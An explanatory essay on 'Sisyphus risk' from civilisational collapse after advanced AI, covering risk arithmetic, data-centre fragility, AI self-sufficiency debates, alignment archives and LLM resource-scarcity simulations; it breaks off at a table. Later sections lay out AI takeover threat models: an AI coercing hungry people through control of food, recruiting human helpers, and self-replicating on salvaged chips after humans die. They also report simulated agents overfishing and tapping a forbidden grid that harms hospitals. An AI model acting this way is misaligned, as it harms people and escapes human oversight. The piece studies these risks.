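In the rerun, too, most of the danger is that people lose control over the future, not that they go extinct. In a later comment, MacAskill puts the chance that any event by 2100 permanently stops life from Earth spreading to the stars at less than 1%. He thinks that humans would probably survive an AI takeover (perhaps an 80% chance or more) and that the AI would go on to settle space. Parts of the essay use "extinction" as shorthand, but the model's *p* has to include loss of control, because otherwise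 a 10% risk from AI would be far above what MacAskill believes.

### Repeated setbacks

A society that survives the rerun could suffer another setback. To cover this, MacAskill assumes that every run has the same *p* and *q*. Let *E* be the chance that humanity eventually fails, counted from the start of a run. It fails during that run with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)*q*, it survives but suffers a setback, and is then back where it started, with the same chance *E* of eventual failure. So:

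*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q* · *E*

Collecting the terms in *E* on one side gives:

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

With *p* at 17% and *q* at 10%, *E* is about 18.5%, barely above the 18.4% for a single setback, because a second setback is unlikely. If *q* is 50%, *E* rises to about 29%. As *q* approaches 100%, so does *E*, even when each run is fairly safe, because humanity keeps repeating the dangerous period until it fails.

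The formula also shows whether it is better to make AI safer or to prevent setbacks. Lowering *p* slightly reduces *E* in proportion to 1 − *q*, while lowering *q* by the same amount reduces it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). Lowering *q* therefore helps more only if *p*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *q*. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than a quarter, *q* has to be above 75%, whatever the value of *p*. If *p* is 10%, *q* has to be above 91%. With Ord's 17% for *p* and a 10% chance of a setback, taking one percentage point off *p* reduces *E* more than six times as much as taking one off *q*.

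Percentage points may be the wrong unit, as one commenter noted. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, a one-point cut in *p* is worth 5.6 times as much as a one-point cut in *q*. But one point is a tenth of *p* and a fiftieth of *q*. If reducing either danger by a tenth takes the same effort, the two options are almost equally good. The model doesn't include costs, so it can't determine how to divide money between AI safety and, say, preventing nuclear war.

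### Whether the second attempt would be more dangerous

MacAskill expects *p*₂ to be higher than *p*, whereas the models so far have mostly treated them as equal. Governance might be worse after a collapse, and survivors might inherit dangerous technologies without the habits and rules that had kept them safe. He also thinks that present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, although he calls this a low bar. If so, a society that replaced it would probably do worse, just as the child of an exceptionally tall parent is usually shorter than the parent. Part of this argument is about whether democracy would return after a collapse, and there is some historical evidence on that question.

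To illustrate, MacAskill supposes that the first-run risk is 5%, the rerun risk 20% and the chance of a setback 10%. The Sisyphus risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2%, which is about 40% of the first-run risk. Someone who thinks that present society is handling AI unusually badly could swap the first-run and rerun risks. The Sisyphus risk would then be 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.4%, which is a fiftieth of the new 20% first-run risk. We can observe only one society, so nobody knows whether it is handling AI better or worse than most would.

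Depleted resources could also make the second attempt worse. An industrial society uses the most accessible coal, oil and ores first, so its successors have to work harder for what remains, though they could salvage metal from the ruins until it corroded. If rebuilding took longer and left people exposed to dangerous weapons for longer, the total risk would rise even if the risk per year stayed the same. But a shortage of energy could slow the development of AI and give people more time to prepare, so it could either raise or lower the risk from AI in particular.

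The main argument that a second attempt at advanced AI would be safer is that people would have been warned by the first. MacAskill accepts that survivors might build more cautious institutions and know what had gone wrong. One commenter added that a recovering society would study its predecessor intensively, out of curiosity and because the discoveries would be very valuable. It would probably learn early that the previous civilisation had built something like human-level AI. Governments could then start preparing decades before the technology arrived, which no government did the first time.

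The commenter recognised that the same discovery could speed up the race. Investors would know from the start that AI is profitable and roughly which methods work, so they might fund it much earlier. It also matters how much of its predecessor's alignment work survives for the society to recover.

The survivors' descendants might also draw the wrong lesson from the collapse. In most versions of MacAskill's story, the first society develops AI safely and then collapses for another reason, so its descendants might learn to fear pandemics or nuclear weapons and conclude that AI had been harmless.

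MacAskill doubts that such memories last, because he doesn't think the influenza pandemic of 1918 left the world better prepared for Covid-19, let alone that the plagues of the sixth century did. A commenter replied that the response to Covid-19 was probably better than it would have been without earlier pandemics, and pointed to the rapid development of vaccines.

Ord's account of the pandemic partly supports both of them. Science improved quickly, with several vaccines ready within a year when the previous record was ten years. But many specialists had expected governments to overspend on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, and instead spending was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous carried on much as before, although investigators were about evenly split on whether a laboratory leak had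 caused the pandemic. Political caution hardly increased even among people who had just lived through a disaster, so it's hard to expect much from a society that knows of one only from ruins and old books.

### What surviving once would reveal

The most important objection in the comments is that surviving the first run would be evidence that the risk was low all along. Someone who says that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe may mean that the outcome is a matter of luck, like the roll of a ten-sided die. Or they may mean that AI is either safe or deadly and they aren't sure which. One commenter compared the second case to a coin with either two heads or two tails, which will always land heads if it has done so once.

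The difference strongly affects *p*₂. Three people could all put the first-run risk at 10% and still give very different estimates for the rerun.

The first thinks that the 10% is pure chance. Survival tells this person nothing new, so the rerun risk is still 10%.

The second is 80% confident that there is no risk and gives a 20% probability to a risk of 50%, so the average risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The chance of surviving is 90%, made up of 80 percentage points from the case with no risk and 10 from the case in which AI is dangerous. After survival, the probability that AI is dangerous therefore falls from 20% to 10/90, or about 11%. The rerun risk is half of that, about 5.6%.

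The third gives a 10% probability to certain doom and 90% to no risk. Nobody would survive certain doom, so survival proves there was no risk, and the rerun risk is zero.

If the chance of a setback is 10%, the Sisyphus risk is 0.9% for the first person, 0.5% for the second and nothing for the third. In general, the rerun risk is *p* minus *V*/(1 − *p*), where the variance *V* measures how widely a person's beliefs about the true risk are spread. The less someone knows about how dangerous AI is, the more they would learn by surviving the first run. This assumes that the underlying danger is the same in both runs.

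Estimates of AI risk do seem to have a lot of this kind of uncertainty. Ben Garfinkel notes that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, it can be reasonable to put the chance of disaster by default at around 10%. Such a figure mostly reflects how little anyone has worked out. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction in the next five years, with answers ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Disagreement between experts differs from one person's uncertainty, but anyone who takes both ends of that range seriously should expect to learn a lot from surviving.

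MacAskill accepted the objection and agreed that the rerun risk from misaligned AI should be lower than the first-run risk. He added that the risk from engineered pandemics seems to depend more on chance. A society could go decades without anyone releasing a deadly pathogen and then be unlucky, so surviving one run is weaker evidence about the next. Pandemics are therefore more important relative to AI than they are in the simple formula.

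His other reply was that the objection also weakens the case for working on AI safety now. If takeover is either certain or impossible, safety work achieves nothing. It only matters where the outcome is still open, and the rerun risk is real in those cases. Another commenter disagreed that the remaining cases are uninteresting, because if AI takeover is very unlikely, other catastrophes become the main threat to a good future. Both points are about where to put effort, and neither restores the original estimate of Sisyphus risk, which should still be lower for anyone who thinks AI may turn out to be easy to control.

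A better defence of the model is that the second society might build a different kind of AI. Ord describes how leading research moved within about five years from game-playing systems, which had no information about human values, to language models trained on a vast amount of human writing. If alignment proved manageable partly because of that writing, a society that took another technical route could face a harder problem, and the first society's success would be less reassuring. A commenter argued, however, that some alignment techniques closely resemble the techniques that make AI capable. If those alignment techniques are the ones that work, any society that can build advanced AI will probably rediscover how to align it.

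### How likely a setback is once AI is advanced

MacAskill describes several ways a setback could happen, though he doesn't derive the 10% chance from data. AI could make it much easier to engineer a pandemic before society has built good defences. A pandemic would probably miss some isolated groups, such as remote islanders and submarine crews, so even a very bad one is more likely to cause a collapse than extinction. An AI-driven arms race could enlarge nuclear arsenals before a war breaks out. Or people could defeat an attempted AI takeover but lose the power grid in the process.

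The slowest possibility begins with a ban on advanced AI after several frightening accidents. If birth rates also kept falling, the population might fall to a few hundred million by 2400, too few to maintain a chip industry. A commenter doubted this, because groups that have more children would gradually replace those that have fewer. The decline would also take centuries, which would give people time to notice it and change course.

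A stronger objection is that advanced AI could make civilisation much harder to destroy. Robots don't catch diseases or need harvests, and a small number of AI systems could hold the practical knowledge of almost every profession. The commenter who raised this thought that a pandemic could cause a setback only before robots reach human level, and that 10% was therefore too high. MacAskill partly anticipates this objection in his essay, where he claims that several rival powers may control advanced AI for decades, and that AI could make weapons cheaper and wars faster while also improving defences. Another reader said that the essay offers little argument for this.

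The robots could keep power stations running through a pandemic, but a nuclear war would destroy the power stations and many of the robots. The length of the vulnerable period depends on how soon a society has self-sufficient AI after solving alignment. If AI kept running while most people died, the survivors would not need to develop it again, but they would depend on systems that they might not be able to supervise.

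MacAskill suggests that a setback would be less likely if one widely trusted coalition controlled the leading AI, since fewer powers could start a world war. He recognises that such a coalition could also abuse its power permanently. A commenter pointed out that trying to gain that control could cause such a war. Nuclear-armed governments that saw a rival about to take control of the future might attack first, even if they expected the rival to rule kindly.

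Other commenters questioned the 100-year threshold. A catastrophe that set the world back by only ten years could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and such catastrophes are probably more common. A society that had kept its AI safe for several centuries could lose 100 years of progress and still have safe AI. One suggestion was to define a setback by whether it destroys all the aligned superintelligent systems, regardless of the years lost.

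Including smaller setbacks raises *q*, but it should also lower the average *p*₂, because most engineers and books would still be around after ten years. With invented numbers, a 30% chance of a short setback followed by a 3% rerun risk adds about as much danger as a 5% chance of a long setback followed by an 18% rerun risk. Shorter setbacks could therefore add as much Sisyphus risk as the complete collapses the essay focuses on.

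### If the collapse comes before advanced AI

Sisyphus risk arises only if a society collapses after surviving the development of advanced AI. Its descendants then have to develop advanced AI again and face the risk a second time. However safe the second attempt is, it cannot reduce the total risk, so the term (1 − *p*) · *q* · *p*₂ is never negative.

If civilisation collapses before advanced AI exists, it still develops advanced AI only once, but a later society does it. Let *x* be the chance of such a collapse, *p* the AI risk if the present society develops it, and *p*₂ the risk if the later society does. Assuming that people recover and suffer no further setbacks, the total AI risk is (1 − *x*) · *p* + *x* · *p*₂, which differs from *p* by *x* · (*p*₂ − *p*). An early collapse therefore raises AI risk only if the later society would handle AI worse than the present one, and lowers it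 if the later society would handle it better.

In MacAskill's example, the risk from AI is 5% in the first run (*p*) and 20% in the rerun (*p*₂). A 10% chance of collapse then adds 1.5 percentage points to the total risk if the collapse comes before AI and 1.9 if it comes after. If the two risks are swapped, an early collapse lowers the total by 1.5 points, while a late one still raises it by 0.4. Whether *p*₂ is higher than *p* therefore determines whether an early collapse raises or lowers the risk from AI, but for a late collapse it affects only the size of the increase.

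If civilisation collapses before it develops advanced AI, there is also no evidence from survival that such AI can be controlled, and so no reason to lower the estimate of the risk. Collapses caused by climate change mostly belong in this category. One commenter argued that superintelligent AI would almost certainly solve climate change, so a collapse caused by it would have to come earlier and would not make civilisation develop advanced AI an extra time.

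A collapse in the next few years would fall between the two cases, since AI development is already well under way. It would add risk even if the second society handled AI just as well as the first, because people would have to repeat the part of AI development they had already survived.

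## What AI systems and AI knowledge would survive a collapse

What survives a collapse determines how much of AI development a later society would have to repeat. Running an existing model takes a copy of its weights, a large enough computer and some electricity. Training a new frontier model, one at the leading edge of what AI can do, takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and people to repair them. Making the chips takes an industry spread over several continents. A society could lose these abilities years apart, probably starting with chip-making.

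### The first days without power

Data centres have batteries for short power cuts and diesel generators for longer ones. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) states that the company stores enough fuel on site to run its generators for up to 48 hours. After that, tankers have to bring more. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* calculates that a 500-megawatt site would need about 1.75 million gallons for two days, or 219 tanker loads. Enchanted Rock sells a rival kind of generator, so it has a motive to make diesel look impractical, but the arithmetic is correct. In a national blackout, hospitals and water companies would need the same tankers. Fuel may already be expensive when the blackout starts. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that wars in the Middle East raised diesel prices by up to 80% in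 some regions.

Even a well-organised country might need more than two days to restore its grid. The British grid operator, NESO, must be able to reconnect all demand within five days of a total shutdown, and it pays certain power plants to be ready to start without outside electricity. The UK Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* allows up to seven days for restoration in its worst case, and several months for some critical services if the damage is severe. Britain has never had a total shutdown, so these plans are untested in a real one.

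Carrying out the plans also requires a working state. The UK Cabinet Office lists telephones and fuel deliveries among the things a recovery would require, and a blackout threatens both. *The consequences of large scale blackouts* points out that a hospital can do some of its work without electricity but a telephone network can't. The crews who restart the grid therefore depend on telephones that need power from it. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that such connections alone don't prove a failure will spread, because alternative suppliers and fallback procedures may contain it. In a collapse, though, those suppliers and procedures are among the first things lost.

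Cooling is another weak point. According to Microsoft, data centres use up to 4.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would need 480,000 litres an hour. If the town's water supply failed, the site could overheat even with its generators still running.

If the grid went down and stayed down, most large data centres would stop within days, along with every AI service that depends on them. The exceptions would be sites with their own power source, such as a nearby hydroelectric dam, and people willing to keep it running.

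### Months without repairs

If the electricity stays on but trade and skilled work break down, AI training would be disrupted first, because large training runs need constant repair even in good times. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

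When many chips train a model together, one broken chip can stop all the others because each waits for the rest before it continues. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem gets worse as the number of chips grows. At 100,000 chips, a failure is expected every 18 minutes, and a restart takes up to ten. That leaves eight minutes of useful work out of every 18, or 44%. The paper proposes dividing the chips into groups and restarting only the group with the fault while the others continue, which raises the useful share to 80%.

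The new method still needs spare servers and engineers. In an earlier run on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven faulty machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Using two and a half years of error records from one large system, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that bigger systems would need 5–20% more hardware than they use to cover failures.

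These numbers exaggerate how fast the hardware wears out, since a reboot fixes many interruptions. A poor society could also train models on fewer chips, but a run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 1,000 chips about 25 years, even if nothing broke. Frontier training would end, though people with a few hundred chips could still build small models or fine-tune existing ones.

Running a trained model is much less demanding than training one, and some evidence suggests that computers can run for years without people. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel vessel and put it on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Nobody touched them for two years, and they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. The engineers think this was mainly because the vessel held dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was there to bump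 into the equipment. They had planned for up to five years without maintenance.

This is good evidence about the servers but very little evidence about the systems that support them. Their electricity came by cable from the Orkney grid, which people were maintaining, and the sea cooled them. Each server drew about 280 watts, far less than a server full of modern AI chips. Still, the evidence suggests that after a collapse, a data center's power and cooling would fail before its computers did.

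A grid could fail for months if it lost its large transformers, which are slow to replace. Rivers (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, models how solar storms can overheat transformers by driving currents through power lines. In the model, even a once-in-10,000-years storm would leave only about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months or years. But the model assumes there are spares for a third of the transformers, and a society in collapse would have trouble delivering those spares and could not make more once they ran out.

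The staff who maintain AI hardware also need food. *Assessing the impact of catastrophic electricity loss on the food supply chain* considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States whose electromagnetic pulse cuts off power to most of the mainland. If recovery took a year, the outage could cause famine. Few technicians would then keep coming to work to replace memory chips unless someone gave them food in return.

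### Years without new chips

After several years, the supply of chips becomes the limit. The research group AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. Others expect chips to last decades if they are kept cool and free of dust, and the undersea servers suggest that gentle conditions help. A data centre that started with 100,000 chips and lost a tenth of those remaining each year would still have about 35,000 after ten years, which is plenty for running models. People could also reuse parts from broken machines.

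Replacing the chips would be far harder than conserving them. Only a few companies can do each step of chip-making, and AI Impacts notes that they are in different parts of the world, so the loss of one region could halt production everywhere. Much of their engineers' knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people pick it up by doing the job and rarely write it down. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines, the textbooks and the rest of the economy remain. Even then, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the missing employees knew particular things about particular machines.

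### Open-weight models on local computers

An open-weight model could outlast nearly all of this. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes and fits in the memory of some desktop computers. If the computer draws 500 watts, eight hours of use takes 4 kilowatt-hours. Three 400-watt solar panels, which can last 30 years, would supply that in four hours of full sun, with a little left over for losses. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid goes down, but a competent electrician could rewire them and find batteries.

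The owner would have had to download the model beforehand, and it would be weaker than the best models in the data centres. It would also receive no new information or corrections. It would probably still be valuable to most survivors as a source of advice on wells, infections and broken engines when the specialists were dead or unreachable.

Nobody outside would be supervising a surviving copy of an open-weight model. When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can look for dangerous requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, even now. A collapse would shut down the supervised services and leave the downloaded copies, which would then make up a much larger share of the AI still running. The refusals that a developer trained into the weights would survive, but someone with the right skills and a few chips could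 remove them with further training.

Police and public health agencies, which might have caught someone misusing AI, would be weaker or gone. A militia with a working model could have better advice on weapons than any of its neighbours had. It would still need materials and equipment to make them, which would be scarcer, and there would be fewer crowded airports through which to spread a disease.

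AI takeover by a surviving system seems much less likely. A model on an isolated computer has no network to spread through and few machines to control. It would mainly influence the people who asked it questions, though they might have no other expert to check its answers with.

### When AI could do without people

Data centres would fail after a collapse mostly because people stopped bringing fuel and parts. Self-sufficient AI would not have this weakness. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, counts AI as self-sufficient if the AI systems and their machines could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead. They would have to keep the power stations going, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the robots that did all this. This depends on what people have built as well as what AI could do in principle, so an AI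 that could run a power station is not self-sufficient if humans still operate all the power stations.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will no longer need humans. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years, and gives a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

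Cotra and Lee partly disagree about robot bodies. Cotra suspects that robots, like self-driving cars before them, are held back more by poor brains than by poor bodies, and AI is improving the brains quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes fine control of force. By the second half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands matched or surpassed human ones for dexterity, which supports Cotra. But they still couldn't match human touch, which can detect a single grain of sand. Lee allows that clumsy hands might be enough if robots were cheap and reliable and people fitted machines with bigger knobs.

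Repair seems the more serious problem. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is useless to most businesses. Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years earlier, the robots seemed ready to be everywhere. They still aren't, though the company has grown a lot since, and Lee suspects that maintenance is part of the reason.

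Factory experience in 2026 gives both of them some support. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year before. One Shanghai factory already uses robots to fit memory cards into servers, a small part of the work that AI would have to take over. But in a car-parts workshop described in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, humanoid robots needed 35 to 40 seconds for a task that a skilled worker does in about 15. After about 15,000 practice grasps, they succeeded slightly more than 98% of the time. That rate is respectable in a factory where people can pick up dropped parts, but without them, one failure in 50 would soon stop the line.

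Robots would also have to exist in huge numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which would cap production at around 500,000 a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. Lee's doubts about repair matter here too, because if a robot lasted five years, a yearly output of 10 million could never sustain more than 50 million robots. Denain and Rivière assume that humans run the factories and largely leave out robots that build robots, which could speed up production considerably once there were enough of them.

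Cotra gives two answers to Lee's story about chip workers vanishing with their tacit knowledge. First, Cotra expects companies to train AI on those skills before anyone vanishes, because automating chip-making is so profitable. Second, a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profit, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and keep people to deal with machine failures. Those failures would be far more common after a collapse, when the usual suppliers and materials were missing.

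A threshold short of full self-sufficiency may matter more than full self-sufficiency itself. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and wants researchers to track this number as it falls. Lee doubts that it could fall to a few thousand soon, because the last tasks that robots can't do are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile has one such task, somebody has to be in Chile. But both can imagine people with cameras and earpieces doing physical work under an AI's direction, and Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots replace all of these workers.

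Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement, but hungry people might if the AI controlled the only working food supply. Cotra warns that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of humans, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover. A collapse could make such helpers easier to recruit, although it would also destroy much of the industry they would run.

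In a later essay, Cotra defines "adequacy" in a sector as the point at which machines can produce something without humans, however slowly. No major sector has reached it. Tractors contribute a lot to farming now, but if people stopped farming, the tractors would stand still and output would fall to zero. Even adequacy in making chips and electricity might not be enough for AI to survive a collapse, because the AI would have to replace its equipment at least as fast as the equipment broke.

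### Whether a hostile AI would need people alive

Until AI is self-sufficient, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. AI Impacts makes this argument against AI takeover scenarios in which every human dies at once. The power stations would stop, the chips would eventually fail, and nobody would be left to make new ones. An AI with long-term goals would have good reason not to take that risk.

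An AI might expect to work out the missing skills afterwards, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding without practising them first. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This seems right for an AI working in secret, but it is less reassuring if companies are eager to automate their chip factories anyway, as Cotra expects, because the practice would then look like ordinary business. The argument also fails for an AI that doesn't care about surviving. AI Impacts accepts this and compares the case to a human murder-suicide.

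One reply is that an AI could run on salvaged hardware while it rebuilt industry. In one scenario, everyone has died, and one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It collects another chip and panel and copies itself. It finds GPUs in houses and many more in abandoned data centres. When one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Eventually there are enough copies to begin making chips, perhaps by drawing the circuits with beams of electrons. That method is far too slow for today's industry, but it needs much simpler machines, and an AI with no competitors could accept the delay.

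In one online debate, a sceptic objected that power stations would fail within days or weeks, then conceded the point once it was clear that the AI had its own solar panels, but added that rebuilding would be painfully slow. The salvage scenario does rebut the claim that an AI must stop running when the grid fails, but it assumes that a very capable AI fits on one chip and that two crude robots can keep each other working outdoors for years. Lee disputes something close to the second assumption. With today's robots, the colony would probably end at the first fault that neither robot could fix, but it might well succeed with the robots Cotra expects by 2036.

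Dependence on people therefore restrains a hostile AI only for a time, which may end without anyone noticing. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do a few remaining jobs, and it isn't clear whether those people could be replaced. Even while dependence keeps an AI from killing everyone, the AI could take control of society and keep people alive to mine the quartz it needs, much as human rulers have depended on the people they ruled.

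Before AI becomes self-sufficient, a deep enough collapse would shut down a hostile AI along with most other AI, so an AI that understood this would have a reason to prevent one. After that point, a collapse would mainly weaken humans.

### What would survive of alignment knowledge

If the AI shuts down, the people who eventually rebuild it will want to know how the first society controlled it. MacAskill thinks they would probably find very little, unless someone prepares for this in advance. Nearly all alignment research exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away when the power is off. The JEDEC standard requires a consumer drive that has reached its rated write limit to keep its data for only one year unpowered at 30°C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40°C. Drives with little use last longer, but not for generations. Hard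 disks hold their magnetic data better, but after decades of disuse their moving parts may need specialist work to spin safely.

Even with a readable drive, people would need compatible chips and many pieces of software to run an old model. Some of that software might not start without contacting a licence server that no longer existed. The hardware would also deteriorate as capacitors dried out and solder joints cracked, and it would probably be unusable by the time anyone could power a data centre again.

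AI experts know which training methods worked, which failed, and which odd model behaviours were worrying. If the world had 2,000 of these experts and a catastrophe killed 99% of people at random, about 20 would be left among 80 million survivors, most of whom would be busy finding food. Farming knowledge would be much more likely to survive, since at least 10 million subsistence farmers would live through the same catastrophe. The remaining AI experts would also have to teach students who had no AI to practise on, and those students would have to teach others, until somebody made chips again.

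Some readers of MacAskill's essay were more hopeful. One argued that the most important ideas in AI would fit in a small book, if the people who found it were prepared to do a lot of work to apply them. This is plausible for the ideas themselves, since a few pages could explain how to train a model on human judgements of its answers, or why a model might behave well only while someone is watching. A later society would not have to rediscover these ideas, even if it had to relearn the practical skills needed to apply them.

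The same reader expected specialist hard drives to survive, assuming recovery would take less than a century. This is much less convincing, because a society thrown back to the technology of 100 years ago could need far longer than 100 years to recover, particularly with few people and no easily accessible fuel. Ordinary drives would be unlikely to last even a century.

Survivors would also have strong reasons to search for the old discoveries, given their value. They would be best equipped to read old disks just before they rebuilt advanced AI, when the knowledge would be most useful. But data stored as electric charge can't be recovered once the charge has leaked away, so searching would help most if someone had left durable records.

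### Archives and refuges

Such records need not be expensive. Acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries in decent conditions, and people can read them with the naked eye or a simple lens. Etched metal lasts too. MacAskill suggests printing the main findings on materials like these and storing copies in several places, so that one fire or flood doesn't destroy them all. One reader had already made a related downloadable archive and offered to add AI safety papers to it, but hadn't updated it for a couple of years. Downloaded copies also have the same weaknesses as other digital storage.

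More ambitious archives hold more but are harder to read. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, has stored copies of its code in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years. Experimental methods write data into quartz glass or DNA. Reading either would require sophisticated equipment, so they would mostly help a society that had already recovered a long way. This matters less for knowledge about alignment than for knowledge about farming, because nobody needs to know how to align an AI before they can build computers.

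An archive could also increase the risk by helping a later society build AI sooner, since even a small book on controlling AI might draw on alignment papers that explain how to train capable models. The archivists could leave out the training instructions and keep the warnings and tests. They would have to decide how much that weakened the rest, since some alignment methods are hard to explain without describing the training they modify.

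MacAskill also proposes refuges, which are secure, well-supplied sites where people could sit out a global catastrophe with their skills and equipment intact. A refuge could preserve tacit knowledge, which books can't, if it included a few alignment researchers and some computers for them to work with. It would cost far more than microfilm, and its residents would have to keep teaching a subject with no immediate use to people who had more pressing things to learn. That seems manageable for a collapse of 10 or 20 years, but microfilm is probably the safer choice for one that lasts several generations.

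## Simulations in which AI agents run short of resources

A society that has partly collapsed might still run AI agents, which would have to work with too little of almost everything. Nobody has seen how agents would behave in those conditions, so researchers have built small simulations, placing language models in games where fish, food or electricity can run out. Each turn, a program describes the situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program works out the consequences.

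These games resemble a real collapse only loosely. In most of them the agent itself is about to starve, but real AI systems don't eat, and a real shortage would mainly harm people. The models may also recognise that the situation is invented. Still, the games can show whether a model will hoard, steal or break a rule that protects people.

A model that behaves badly in a shortage may behave almost as badly without one. Suppose one model steals 30 times in a famine and 29 times when food is plentiful, while another steals five times in a famine and never when food is plentiful. The first model is more dangerous, but the famine changes its behaviour less. To measure the effect of scarcity, researchers also have to run the same game with plentiful supplies, and they did not do this in several well-known experiments.

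### Groups that use up what they share

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a game that many later studies build on. Five agents share a lake that starts full, with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 that remain double and refill the lake, but if each takes 20, no fish are left. The group succeeds if the stock lasts for 12 months. The paper also includes two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories that pollute a river.

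Most groups failed, many of them immediately. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each version of the simulation five times per model. GPT-4o did best and kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 47% and GPT-4 Turbo 40%. Groups of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, used up the resource in the first month every time.

Greed was probably only part of why the models overfished. When each model chose a catch on its own, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at working out the sustainable limit while guessing what the others would take also tended to last longer in the game.

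Among the four most successful models, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by about 22% compared with agents that could. The researchers also added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The sentence is modeled on a moral test associated with Immanuel Kant, which is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gives the agents the sustainable limit, which many of them couldn't calculate, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from moral reasoning rather than from knowing the limit.

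Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per setting, and the same models succeeded and failed as in the original study. They then kept the mathematics but changed the story, making the agents housemates who had to clear away rubbish before the house became unlivable. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three kept the fish going for 12 months in every run, while eight kept the house livable. The housemates also discussed taking turns, which the fishermen never did, perhaps because people often share chores that way in the text the models learned from.

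The mix of agents in a group also affects the outcome. Groups of only GPT-4o mini agents emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o mini joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first, but the others persuaded it to catch less, and the group lasted the year in every run. With three GPT-4o minis and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fish were gone after a month. In the original study, Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on a fair catch, and the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

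Better reasoning may not keep a shared resource from running out if one agent has more power than the rest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tests models in shared-resource games with a dominant agent. In a version that combined dominance with misrepresentation, models answered questions about the game accurately, but the dominant agent's actions often depleted the resource.

GovSim's lake starts full, so the simulation shows whether agents cause a shortage but little about how a shortage affects them. This is still relevant to a strained society that lets AI agents manage its water or fuel, because agents that plan badly could turn a barely sufficient supply into a shortage.

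### A forbidden power supply

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) is the clearest test of scarcity itself. It reports 570 simulations of one game, DECIDE-SIM, at three levels of supply. Four agents, all running the same model, try to stay powered for 13 turns. Each loses one unit of power per turn and needs about 12.5 units to reach the end. An agent can draw from a shared battery or tap the city grid for 10 units at a time. Mohammadi and Yavari told the agents that their primary goal was to survive, but also that the grid served hospitals and homes, that tapping it directly harmed people, and that the rules forbade it.

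In the scarce setting, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. If each agent takes 2.5 units from the battery, all four survive. Agents start with 15 units in the middle setting and 30 in the plentiful one, so they could reach the end without drawing on the battery or the grid.

The table gives the number of times a group tapped the grid per run, averaged over ten runs, for eight of the eleven models.

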